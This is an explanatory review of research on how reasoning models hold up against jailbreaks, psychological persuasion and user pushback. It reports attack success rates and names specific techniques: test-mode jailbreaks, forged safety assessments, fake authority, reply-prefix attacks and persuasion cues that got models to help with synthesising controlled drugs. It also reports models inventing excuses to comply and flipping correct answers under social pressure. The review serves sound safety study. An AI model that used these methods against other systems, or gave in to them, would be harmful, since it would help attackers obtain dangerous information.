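The repair required surprisingly little data. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 problems used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained from the original Qwen model. Each added example contains a chain of thought that works through a request using a written safety policy. They did the same with a Llama model. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, alone and with various jailbreaks.

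| Test | s1.1-7B | Llama 8B | s1.1-7B with safety examples | Llama 8B with safety examples |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Harmful requests alone | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Request put in the past tense | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Response prefix attack | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Varied jailbreaks from another collection | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

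The safety examples contained only plain harmful requests, so the models resisted jailbreaks by generalizing from them. Their mathematics and science scores did not fall. After the added training, however, about 37% of s1.1-7B's safe responses still contained an excuse for complying in the chain of thought. The model refused anyway because it was less compliant overall.

Jailbreaks still succeeded against the repaired models between 14% and 25% of the time, and attackers could presumably do better with repeated attempts. The tests also did not measure how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, which usually happens more when a model is made less compliant. Still, the results count against the view that reasoning and safety necessarily conflict, because the same kind of model, with the same chain of thought, went from answering most harmful requests to refusing nearly all of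 them after a small change in its training.

### Deliberative alignment

The 50 examples resemble a method that OpenAI introduced in December 2024, called deliberative alignment. Earlier safety training mostly showed models which answers were acceptable and left them to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the rules themselves, and how to apply them in its chain of thought:

1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the safety rules that bear on it. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
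2. Another model, which can also see the rules, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the remaining text. To write such chains, the model now has to recall the rules from memory.
4. In a final round of trial and error, the model earns rewards for answers that follow the rules.

This training method requires people to write the rules, but not thousands of example answers. OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than its non-reasoning model GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The method probably explains why some of o1's chains of thought in the study by Zaremba and colleagues begin with references to OpenAI's policies.

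Deliberative alignment's later record is good but uneven. OpenAI also used it for o3-mini, which ranked first in every row of Zhou and colleagues' comparison, and for GPT-OSS, which was the safest of the open-weight families that Li and colleagues tested a year later. But jailbreaks still succeeded against o3-mini 56.6% of the time, and o4-mini, trained the same way, complied with 94% of requests when an attacker filled its reasoning with harmless puzzles, which can keep a model from applying the rules it has learned. OpenAI has since added training against automated attackers and separate programs that screen requests and answers, so the performance of its 2026 models no longer shows how much deliberative alignment contributes.

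### Strong reasoners with weak safeguards

Some of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 refuse almost every harmful request made directly, but almost none that use a simple jailbreak. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported this pattern in FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three attacks broke its safeguards.

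| Attack | Success rate | Time to prepare |
|--|--|--|
| Public jailbreak that pretends the model is in a test mode | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Invented user with special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Reply that opens with a forged safety assessment | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

Someone had posted the first of these attacks on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged. None of the attacks required machine learning expertise.

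FAR.AI found a similar contrast in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the same short opening for each of its replies, it complied with up to 99.4%.

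These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that thinking protects against response prefix attacks. However, the text used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a forged safety assessment, which may work the same way as the forged reasoning that worked on GPT-5.1. The protection Li and colleagues found was also only partial, and many response prefix attacks still succeeded.

The weakness also isn't common to all strong reasoners. When Li and colleagues tried a response prefix attack on commercial models, its success rate on one set of requests rose from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. A company can stop users of its own service from writing the start of a reply, but it can't stop people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and it can't recall copies already downloaded.

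### Whether abler models resist better

Capability and resistance to jailbreaks are only loosely connected among the four leading models that FAR.AI compared. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak at less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for under an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differ far less in ability than in these costs, which suggests that reasoning ability alone does not explain the difference in resistance.

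Newer models also differ in how vulnerable they are to manipulation. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 models, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in the same month. Both rates are low, and the small difference may matter more to someone who can try many times than to a casual user.

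Weaker models are not necessarily safer, either. The US standards agency NIST published an evaluation, conducted with the UK's AI Security Institute, of Kimi K3, an earlier version of Moonshot's model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Yet its safeguards allowed it to help develop ways of exploiting security flaws. Ability and resistance may appear to go together here simply because some developers put more work into both.

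A December 2026 ranking of open-weight models shows no clear relationship between reasoning capability and vulnerability to manipulation. Arena, a company that compares AI models, selected 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave them, without added jailbreaks, to 15 models that could use software tools in a sealed environment. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied least often, in 3.6% of runs, compared with 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

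Arena reports that models complied 2.1% of the time when they started with text and 26.9% when they started by using a tool. This difference does not show that making a model think in writing before acting would have stopped it from complying, because a refusal is usually text, and a model that is going to refuse will therefore tend to start with text.

Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which compares models by combining four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This makes the index useful for choosing a model, but the combined score is less suitable for testing whether more capable models are harder to manipulate, because they might score higher just by being better at recognising harmless requests.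 The jailbreak test on its own would be a fairer comparison, though differences could still reflect safety training or screening programs around the model instead of reasoning.

### What a successful jailbreak yields

An attack success rate treats all successes alike, but a capable model can do more harm with each one. A rough measure of the benefit to an attacker is

expected help per attempt = chance of success × usefulness of a successful response

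Suppose jailbreaks succeed 60% of the time on a weak model whose responses provide 20% of the help an attacker needs, and 30% of the time on a strong model whose responses provide 80%. The expected help is 12% from the weak model and 24% from the strong one, so the strong model is twice as useful to the attacker even though jailbreaks succeed on it half as often.

Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models give more useful harmful responses than their non-reasoning counterparts. For requests that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, they scored the responses with programs designed to predict how helpful people would find them. R1 scored higher than V3, and the distilled Llama scored higher than the original. Such programs may give higher scores to long, well-organised answers, which reasoning models tend to write, so a higher score does not prove that a response would help more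 in practice.

In a second, more realistic test, the models tried to trick another model, which played a victim with a personal profile, into revealing information or running harmful software. A grading model scored their skill from 0 to 5. R1 was the more skilled attacker, averaging 2.89 against V3's 2.17, with a larger difference in persuasion (3.78 against 2.58). Neither model refused to take part in any of the 200 conversations.

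With current models, jailbreaks do little to offset this by damaging the model's answers, although an elaborate disguise could in principle confuse a model or leave it less room to work on the actual request. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from May 2026, found that more capable models keep more of their ability under a jailbreak. Resistance therefore has to improve faster than ability for the risk to fall. If a new model's harmful answers are twice as useful as its predecessor's, its developer has to halve the attack success rate to keep the expected help to an attacker the same.

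## Persuasion techniques from psychology tried on reasoning models

Many jailbreaks exploit features specific to language models, such as letting the user write the opening of the model's reply, but ordinary persuasion takes no technical knowledge. If a chain of thought helps a model detect flattery or false urgency, reasoning models should be hard to persuade.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested persuasion techniques from psychology on three reasoning models in 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised the rate at which the models helped with restricted requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The researchers conclude that reasoning models resist persuasion better than older models but are not immune. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning models are not immune, but weak evidence that they resist persuasion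 better than older models.

### Seven principles and an insult

The psychologist Robert Cialdini has long argued that seven kinds of cue make people more likely to say yes. In a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, tried all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. In half of the conversations, the user asked the model for a harmless insult. Each persuasive prompt had a control, a similar prompt without the cue.

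| Principle | Control | Persuasive version | Rate of compliance |
|--|--|--|--|
| Authority | Someone who knows nothing about AI said the model would help | A famous AI developer said so | 32% → 72% |
| Commitment | The user asks for the insult straight away | The user first gets the model to use a milder insult | 19% → 100% |
| Liking | The user praises human beings | The user praises the model | 28% → 50% |
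| Reciprocity | The user spent a little time helping the model | The user spent all their time helping it | 12% → 23% |
| Scarcity | The model has unlimited time to help | The model has 60 seconds | 13% → 85% |
| Social proof | 8% of other models agreed to such requests | 92% of other models agreed | 90% → 96% |
| Unity | Few people understand the user | The model does, and feels like family | 2% → 47% |

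The other half of the conversations asked how to make a regulated anaesthetic. Over both requests, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

### The test on reasoning models

The main study used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning on throughout. The researchers dropped the insult request and instead asked each time for help making one of six substances regulated in the United States.

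They took candidates from official lists, grouped them by type of drug, and asked models about each one without any persuasion. From each of six groups they then drew a substance that models neither always refused nor always helped with. This left room for compliance to rise or fall. The total number of conversations was

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 repeats = 126,000

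A language model graded each response as no, partial or full compliance. A partly compliant response gave some of the method but withheld details the user would need. Two people graded a sample of 70 conversations, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of about 0.73. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the headline rates count partial compliance as success. Many of the successes may therefore have been of little practical use.

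Imperfect grading probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. If a grader catches 90% of successes and counts 10% of failures as successes in both control and persuasive conversations, it would report a true rise of 20 points as 16, according to Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for measured rates.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive version | Rise in points |
|--|--|--|--|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
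| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Some were very large. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with one substance 6% of the time when the prompt said a stranger was asking and 66% of the time when it said "your sister" was.

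Each percentage in the table comes from 9,000 conversations, so chance is a minor concern. The wording of the prompts is a larger one, because the researchers wrote only one pair for each principle. The results measure very precisely how models respond to those seven pairs, but they are weak evidence of how models would respond to other flattery or other claims of authority. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles.

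### What the controls reveal

Commitment accounts for about a third of the average rise, and of all the principles, its control differs most from the persuasive version. In the published example, the user in the control asks only about the target substance. In the persuasive version, the user first asks about an easier substance and gets an answer, so the conversation already contains an example of the model complying when the user asks about the target. Many-shot attacks also rely on such examples, and their success can be explained without assuming that the model wants to be consistent.

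The model's own compliance does seem to be what matters. In the reciprocity prompts, the user supplied instructions for an easier substance, and compliance stayed at 24% to 31%. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models clearly harmful workplace requests and software tools for carrying them out. Merely claiming that the model had cooperated earlier also had little effect, raising harmful actions from 12.3% to 15.0%.

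The bare question is also a useful baseline for the other principles. It succeeded 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for liking, reciprocity, authority and unity. The persuasive prompts for the six principles other than commitment averaged 46%, so if the published example is typical, simply asking would have worked about as well as using those techniques.

This is possible because the controls were not neutral. For example, the unity control cast the model as a chemistry student approached by a stranger with a question. A stranger asking about a controlled substance may look suspicious, and changing the stranger to a sister removed that suspicion. Matched controls are the right way to test whether a cue changes a model's behaviour, and the study shows convincingly that it does. But they do not measure how much an attacker gains, so the researchers' warning that everyday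 persuasion gives anyone an easy way past a model's safeguards goes further than their results.

### Whether reasoning models resist more

Persuasion raised compliance by 16 points on reasoning models, much less than the 39 points on GPT-4o mini. Meincke and colleagues note that the older study used a smaller, non-reasoning model and an easier request, the insult. The easier request can't explain much of the difference, because persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the anaesthetic.

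Model size may explain more. The preliminary study included further tests, one of them on GPT-4o, a larger model that also doesn't reason before answering. The table compares these tests in both points and odds ratios, because the same rise in points means different things at different starting rates. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with persuasion divided by the odds without it.

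| Test | Control | Persuasion | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-4o mini, original two requests | 33.4% | 72.1% | 38.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, five further requests | 22.2% | 50.6% | 28.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, all seven requests | 23.2% | 33.6% | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Three reasoning models, six substances | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |

By either measure, GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model tested in the preliminary study, looked more resistant to persuasion than the reasoning models tested later. The GPT-4o figures exclude 22 of 49 comparisons, in which the model complied every time without persuasion or never complied at all. With those included, the average rise in compliance was at most about 6 points.

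The researchers adjusted their prompts to suit GPT-4o mini and reused them on GPT-4o, but wrote new ones for the reasoning models. The requests also differed, and the older study graded responses only as yes or no. Because of these differences, neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning or shows that reasoning is a weakness.

The choice of substances also matters, because models were undecided about all six, and a cue can shift an undecided model much further than a decided one. If the odds ratio stayed at 1.9, persuasion would raise a compliance rate of 35% to 51%, but a rate of 1% only to 1.9%. A 16-point rise should therefore not be expected for requests that models firmly refuse. Bonás and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Claimed approval, the most effective of their five kinds of pressure, raised harmful actions by less than 3 points, and saying that everyone does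 it lowered them to 10.7%. The models' instructions had a much larger effect. Telling models to weigh the ethics of a request and refuse harmful ones cut harmful actions from 13.6% to 2.8% overall.

The missing experiment is easy to describe. Researchers would run the same prompts on the same model with thinking on and off, and calculate

effect of thinking = (rise from persuasion with thinking on) − (rise from persuasion with thinking off)

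A negative result would mean that thinking protects the model from persuasion. The experiment would also need conversations without persuasion, because thinking might change how often a model helps with these substances regardless of persuasion. GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort is adjustable, so at least part of this experiment is practical.

Other comparisons leave the question open. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that most of nine reasoning models resisted user pressure on factual answers better than ordinary models did. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on web pages with planted appeals based on the seven principles, together with other tricks. The most susceptible model, DeepSeek-R1 at 43%, and the least susceptible, GPT-5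 at 13%, were both reasoning models.

### When a model notices the tactic

The best evidence that reasoning helps models resist persuasion comes from their chains of thought, where they sometimes identified the technique. One model responded to praise by writing, "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when models detect a tactic, they do the opposite of what the user wants and "compliance rates plummet". People also become harder to persuade when they recognise a sales technique.

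Scarcity was difficult to use because newer models sometimes responded that time pressure would not work on them. Instead of announcing a deadline, the researchers put a countdown among routine technical details, where it looked less like an attempt at persuasion. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that very simple tactics such as offering a bribe no longer make much difference.

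The 16-point rise may therefore understate how much resistance has improved, because the persuaders had adapted their prompts. GPT-4o mini complied when a prompt announced a 60-second limit, whereas the newer models were tested with a disguised limit. Running the old prompts on the new models, and the new prompts on GPT-4o mini, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

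It is less certain that noticing a tactic causes the refusal. The researchers have not published how often models named a tactic, or how often the models that named one still complied. Models probably notice clumsy prompts more often, and those prompts might fail even when unnoticed. A model already inclined to refuse might also mention the flattery as one of its reasons.

Yong and Bach's method for studying excuses could settle whether noticing a persuasion tactic helps a model resist it. Researchers would take a chain of thought that names the tactic, replace that sentence with a neutral one, and let the model continue from there. If compliance rose, noticing had helped. They could also add a sentence naming the tactic to chains that lacked one. If that reduced compliance, developers might train models to look for persuasion before they answer, though a model that did this too readily could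 become hostile towards users who are merely polite.

### The "parahuman" explanation

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour parahuman, meaning that models act as if they had human motives without having human feelings or experience. They don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they suggest two possible causes in training. The text that models learn from contains many exchanges in which people defer to experts, return favours and help relatives, so a model may learn that agreement tends to follow such cues. Developers then train models on human ratings, which tend to favour polite and cooperative answers, and this may teach a model to respond to social pressure as an agreeable person would.

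The account is plausible, and it explains why the same cues work on models from three companies. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommends it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. This seems to support the account, because human writing contains few examples of people deferring to the majority opinion of machines. But the social proof prompts in Meincke and colleagues' preliminary study cited the behaviour of other language models, and these raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the anaesthetic request from 1.0% to 17.5%, so the remark may apply only to newer models.

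The effects of some cues can also be explained without social motives. The main study's social proof prompt said that students commonly look into the synthesis in question. If true, that would be evidence that the request was ordinary coursework. A famous chemist likewise has more legitimate reasons to ask than a stranger. Believing such claims without evidence is a different weakness from giving in to pressure, and the remedy would be to teach the model to discount claims it can't check.

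A sister's request carries no such information. However, the prompt had the model play a student, who might well help a sister. The model may have been writing what its character would do, which would make the result closer to a role-play jailbreak than to persuasion. Four of the seven published examples use the student role, so the same problem could affect more than the unity result. Repeating the prompts with the cue but without the role would test this.

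Because persuasion still works with reasoning on, the researchers suggest that the susceptibility comes from patterns absorbed during training rather than from the explicit reasoning. Ri and colleagues' finding that a model's refusal is often predictable from its first token is consistent with this. But persuasion could also work through the reasoning itself. A model might treat the user's cue as a reason to help, much as Yong and Bach's models helped after inventing innocent reasons of their own. Persuasion would still work with reasoning on in either case, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

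### Persuasion in less familiar languages

A model presumably has to understand an appeal to be persuaded by it, so better language skills could make a model easier to persuade. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in several languages in *IndicSafeEval* and reached roughly this conclusion.

Researchers rewrote 300 harmful questions using six persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority and to logic, and translated the rewritten questions from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They tested these on five open-weight models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. For three of the models, they also compared the persuasive versions with the plain questions. Persuasion raised the attack success rate by 39.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 31.6 for Gemma3-4B and 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which already answered many of the plain questions.

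| Language | Average success of persuasive prompts |
|--|--|
| Hindi | 72.3% |
| Marathi | 66.5% |
| Bengali | 66.4% |
| English | 66.2% |
| Punjabi | 58.6% |

Mondal and colleagues suggest that models are easier to persuade in languages they know well, and that low persuasion rates in other languages may reflect poor language skills rather than good safety training. Their clearest example is Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English. Persuasive prompts succeeded against it 68.3% of the time in Hindi, but only 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi.

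Without that model, however, Hindi no longer has the highest average. The other four models averaged about 76% in Bengali, 74% in Marathi, 73% in Hindi and 67% in Punjabi. English, which all five models should know well, did not stand out either. In a further test on requests about physical harm, GPT-4o mini was least vulnerable in Hindi (34.8%) and much more vulnerable in Bengali (52.7%) and Punjabi (52.2%).

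Where the measured success rate is lower in a language the model handles less well, the appeals may still have worked but produced bad answers. The researchers checked this with Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. When they told the model to reply in English, the success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. Evidently, the model understood many of the Punjabi appeals well enough to act on them, but some of its Punjabi answers were too poor for the grader to count.

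Weak language skills can also make a model less safe, because it may fail to recognise a harmful request or to apply what it learned in safety training. Bonás and colleagues told 30 models to refuse harmful requests, but 14 took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, and 4 did so less often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 1.2% in English and 40.2% in Hindi. The test required only a short command to a software tool, so poor Hindi hindered the models less than it would in a long written answer.

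Both studies mostly report how often models did something harmful in each language, which mixes the effect of persuasion with the models' ability to refuse and to answer. A better measure would be how much persuasion increases the rate of harmful behavior over the plain request in each language, with every reply in English. Repeating that test with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning helps a model recognize manipulation or only understand what the user wants.

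## Reasoning models pressed to give up correct answers

A user can sometimes get a model to change its answer just by continuing to disagree, without flattery or an invented authority. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user who has offered no new evidence.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University led by Yubo Li published two studies in 2026 on whether models give up correct answers under pressure. In the first, most reasoning models held on to correct answers better than an older model that does not reason before answering. In the second, turning on thinking in one model prevented more than half of the cases in which it gave up a correct answer. In about half of the remaining cases, the chain of thought still reached the right answer.

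### Eight rounds of pushback

For the February study, Li and colleagues gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law, history and common misconceptions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user pushed back eight times in the same conversation. The eight messages, in random order, were:

- a simple "Are you sure?"
- flat disagreement
- a suggestion that a particular wrong answer was right
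- pretended agreement with a wrong answer, as if the model had given it
- disappointment
- an insult
- a claim to be an expert who knows the answer is wrong
- a claim that most people disagree

None of these gives a reason to change the answer, so holding firm was always correct. A model that never changed its mind, even when a user was right, would get a perfect score.

The main measure was position-weighted consistency, which Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, had introduced for an earlier set of models. It adds up the rounds in which the model is right, giving less weight to each successive round:

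score = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + … + s₈γ⁸

Here s₀ is the score for the first answer, and s₁ to s₈ are the scores for the answers after each challenge. A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. The weight γ is between 0 and ½.

Because γ is below ½, each round counts for more than all later rounds combined. With γ = 0.4, a model that withstands only the first of eight challenges scores 1.40, while a model that fails only the first scores 1.27. This ordering makes sense if users act on the first reply they get. But the score hardly changes when a model gives in during the fifth round, so simpler measures are useful too.

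| Model | Correct at first | Correct over eight follow-ups | Position-weighted score | Flipped at least once |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.79 | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 1.78 | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 1.77 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 1.77 | 13% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 1.80 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 1.76 | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 1.75 | 20% |
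| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 1.73 | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 1.67 | 52% |
| GPT-4o (does not reason first) | 78% | 91.5% | 1.69 | – |

The last column gives the number of questions on which a model flipped as a share of those it first answered correctly. The follow-up column also covers only questions the model first answered correctly, so GPT-5.1's apparent rise from 82.6% to 98.9% does not show that it corrected its mistakes, although Li and colleagues interpret such rises that way.

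Eight of the nine reasoning models had significantly higher position-weighted scores than GPT-4o. The effect sizes, calculated by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores, ranged from 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.40 for Grok-4.1. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Claude 4.5 was the exception, with no significant difference. On the plain average over eight rounds, it did significantly worse than GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 was also slightly behind GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy fell from 95% after the first challenge to 78% after the fourth, which the position-weighted score barely reflects. Claude also had more correct answers to defend, presumably including some on harder questions, but this can't explain much because Grok-4.1 had almost as many and flipped on only 14% of them.

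Most flips were temporary. The most common pattern in every model was to stay wrong for at least two rounds and then return to the correct answer. Claude 4.5 was unusually unstable, switching between right and wrong answers at least three times on 94 questions.

The only baseline is a GPT-4o version from November 2024. It was the most consistent of the six models in the 2025 study, so it sets a fairly high standard for models of its time. But it differs from the nine newer models in age and training, and in most cases in developer. The exception also depends on the choice of baseline, because Claude 4.5's score of 1.67 is not a clear improvement on GPT-4o but is one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 1.51 in 2025.

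### Which pressures worked

Suggesting a particular wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest flip rate of the eight messages on every model. The effects of the other messages varied more by model. Claude 4.5 was especially vulnerable to the claim that most people disagreed. In one published example, it correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus in response to this claim. OpenAI's models mostly resisted the same claim but were more affected by insults and expressions of disappointment. "Are you sure?" almost never changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers, though it had a moderate effect on DeepSeek-R1. Claims of expertise were the least effective overall.

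Li and colleagues sorted the flips into five failure types. The first four depend mainly on which message came before the flip, so the number of messages in each type matters.

| Failure type | What came before the flip | Flips | Flips per message |
|--|--|--|--|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?" or flat disagreement | 338 | 169 |
| Social conformity | Claimed expertise, claimed majority or pretended agreement | 337 | 112 |
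| Suggestion hijacking | A wrong suggestion | 155 | 155 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Disappointment or an insult | 278 | 139 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Any message, in conversations where the answer kept changing | 239 | – |

They emphasise that self-doubt and social conformity make up half of all failures. But three of the eight messages count towards social conformity, and per message it was the least common of the first four types. Suggestion hijacking looks rare only because a single message counts towards it. It was Grok-4.1's main weakness, accounting for 44 of its 92 flips.

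For all nine models, the number of cases labeled "reasoning fatigue" equals the number of conversations in which the answer changed at least three times. The term is supposed to mean that a model's reasoning gets worse in later rounds, but these counts show only that the answers were unstable, not that worse reasoning caused the changes.

### Confidence as a warning sign

If a model were less confident in its wrong answers, a developer could use its confidence to decide when it should stick to its answer. The 2025 study found that GPT-4o's accuracy rose and fell with its confidence. In the February study, the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.08, not significantly different from zero. Choosing the more confident of a right and a wrong answer would identify the right one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test seems to cover only one model, because its roughly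 580 answers are about as many as a single model first got right.

Average confidence was 96.1%, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model talks itself into certainty by writing long justifications. But the way they measured confidence also pushes the figure up. They took the probabilities that the model gave to five tokens in a fixed closing phrase and calculated

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅)^(1/5)

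Only the fifth token is the answer. The first four spell out "The correct answer:", which a model can write with near certainty even when it is unsure of the answer. If the first four probabilities are 100% and the answer gets 50%, the formula gives 87%. Under the same assumption, a confidence of 96.1% would mean a probability of about 82% for the answer itself. The model may therefore be less overconfident than it looks, but correcting for this would not make confidence much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

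The weak correlation matters for a defence that had helped GPT-4o. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote the model's confidence scores into the conversation, which raised its average accuracy under pressure across all questions from 71.3% to 74.8%. In the February study, accuracy was 98.3% with the same method, 98.5% with no defence, and 98.9% with random numbers in place of the real scores. This suggests that the content of the scores did not matter, but accuracy without a defence was already so high that there was almost no room for improvement.

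### The same model with thinking on and off

Testing the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing GPT-4o with newer models. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models factual questions and had them either answer directly or reason step by step first. They then added a user's tentative wrong guess to the questions. The table shows how often this made a model drop a correct answer for the guess.

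| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|--|--|--|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more so. Only o3-mini was trained as a reasoning model. It thinks before answering with or without visible steps, so its figures show only the effect of writing those steps out.

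A wrong answer usually swayed the models more when it was attributed to a Stanford professor than when the user offered it as their own guess. Claimed expertise had a weak effect in the February study, but the expert there said only that the model was wrong and didn't give it a specific answer to switch to.

Feng and colleagues also read the chains of thought from three open-weight models in cases where reasoning had kept the model from switching answers. Most often, the model ignored the user's suggestion in its reasoning, neither rejecting it nor giving the suggested option extra attention. Models can evidently resist a suggestion without naming it as a problem, though they sometimes name a persuasion tactic.

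*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), the May study, tested Qwen3-32B, a model with a real thinking mode. The model went through eight rounds of nearly the same messages, once with thinking on and once with it off. The questions were the 700 general-knowledge questions from the earlier studies and 700 harder ones from MMLU-Pro, most with ten answer options. Qwen3-32B also judged its own reasoning. For the first flip on each question, it reread its chain of thought, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and reported which option the chain supported.

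| Questions | Thinking | Flip rate | First flips where the chain was still right |
|--|--|--|--|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 34 of 67 (50.7%) |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 23 of 179 (12.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 20 of 40 (50.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 12 of 82 (14.6%) |

The study does not state what the flip rates are percentages of, but dividing the flip counts by the rates gives an estimate. The total is about 558 questions if 67 flips are 12.0%, and about 595 if 179 flips are 30.1%. Both are plausible numbers of initially correct answers out of 700. For MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives only 229 and 221, which is surprisingly few for this model, so some conversations may be missing. The general-knowledge results are therefore safer to break down further.

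With thinking on, flips with a correct chain made up 12.0% × 0.507, or about 6% of the questions. The full breakdown is:

| Outcome on general knowledge | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|--|--|--|
| Never flipped | 88.0% | 69.9% |
| Flipped, chain still right | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Flipped, chain not right | 5.9% | 26.2% |

Thinking reduced the flips in which the argument itself had failed from about 26% of questions to 6%. The flips in which the argument was still right rose by about two points. Chance could explain that rise considering this set alone, but a similar rise on MMLU-Pro makes a small real increase more likely.

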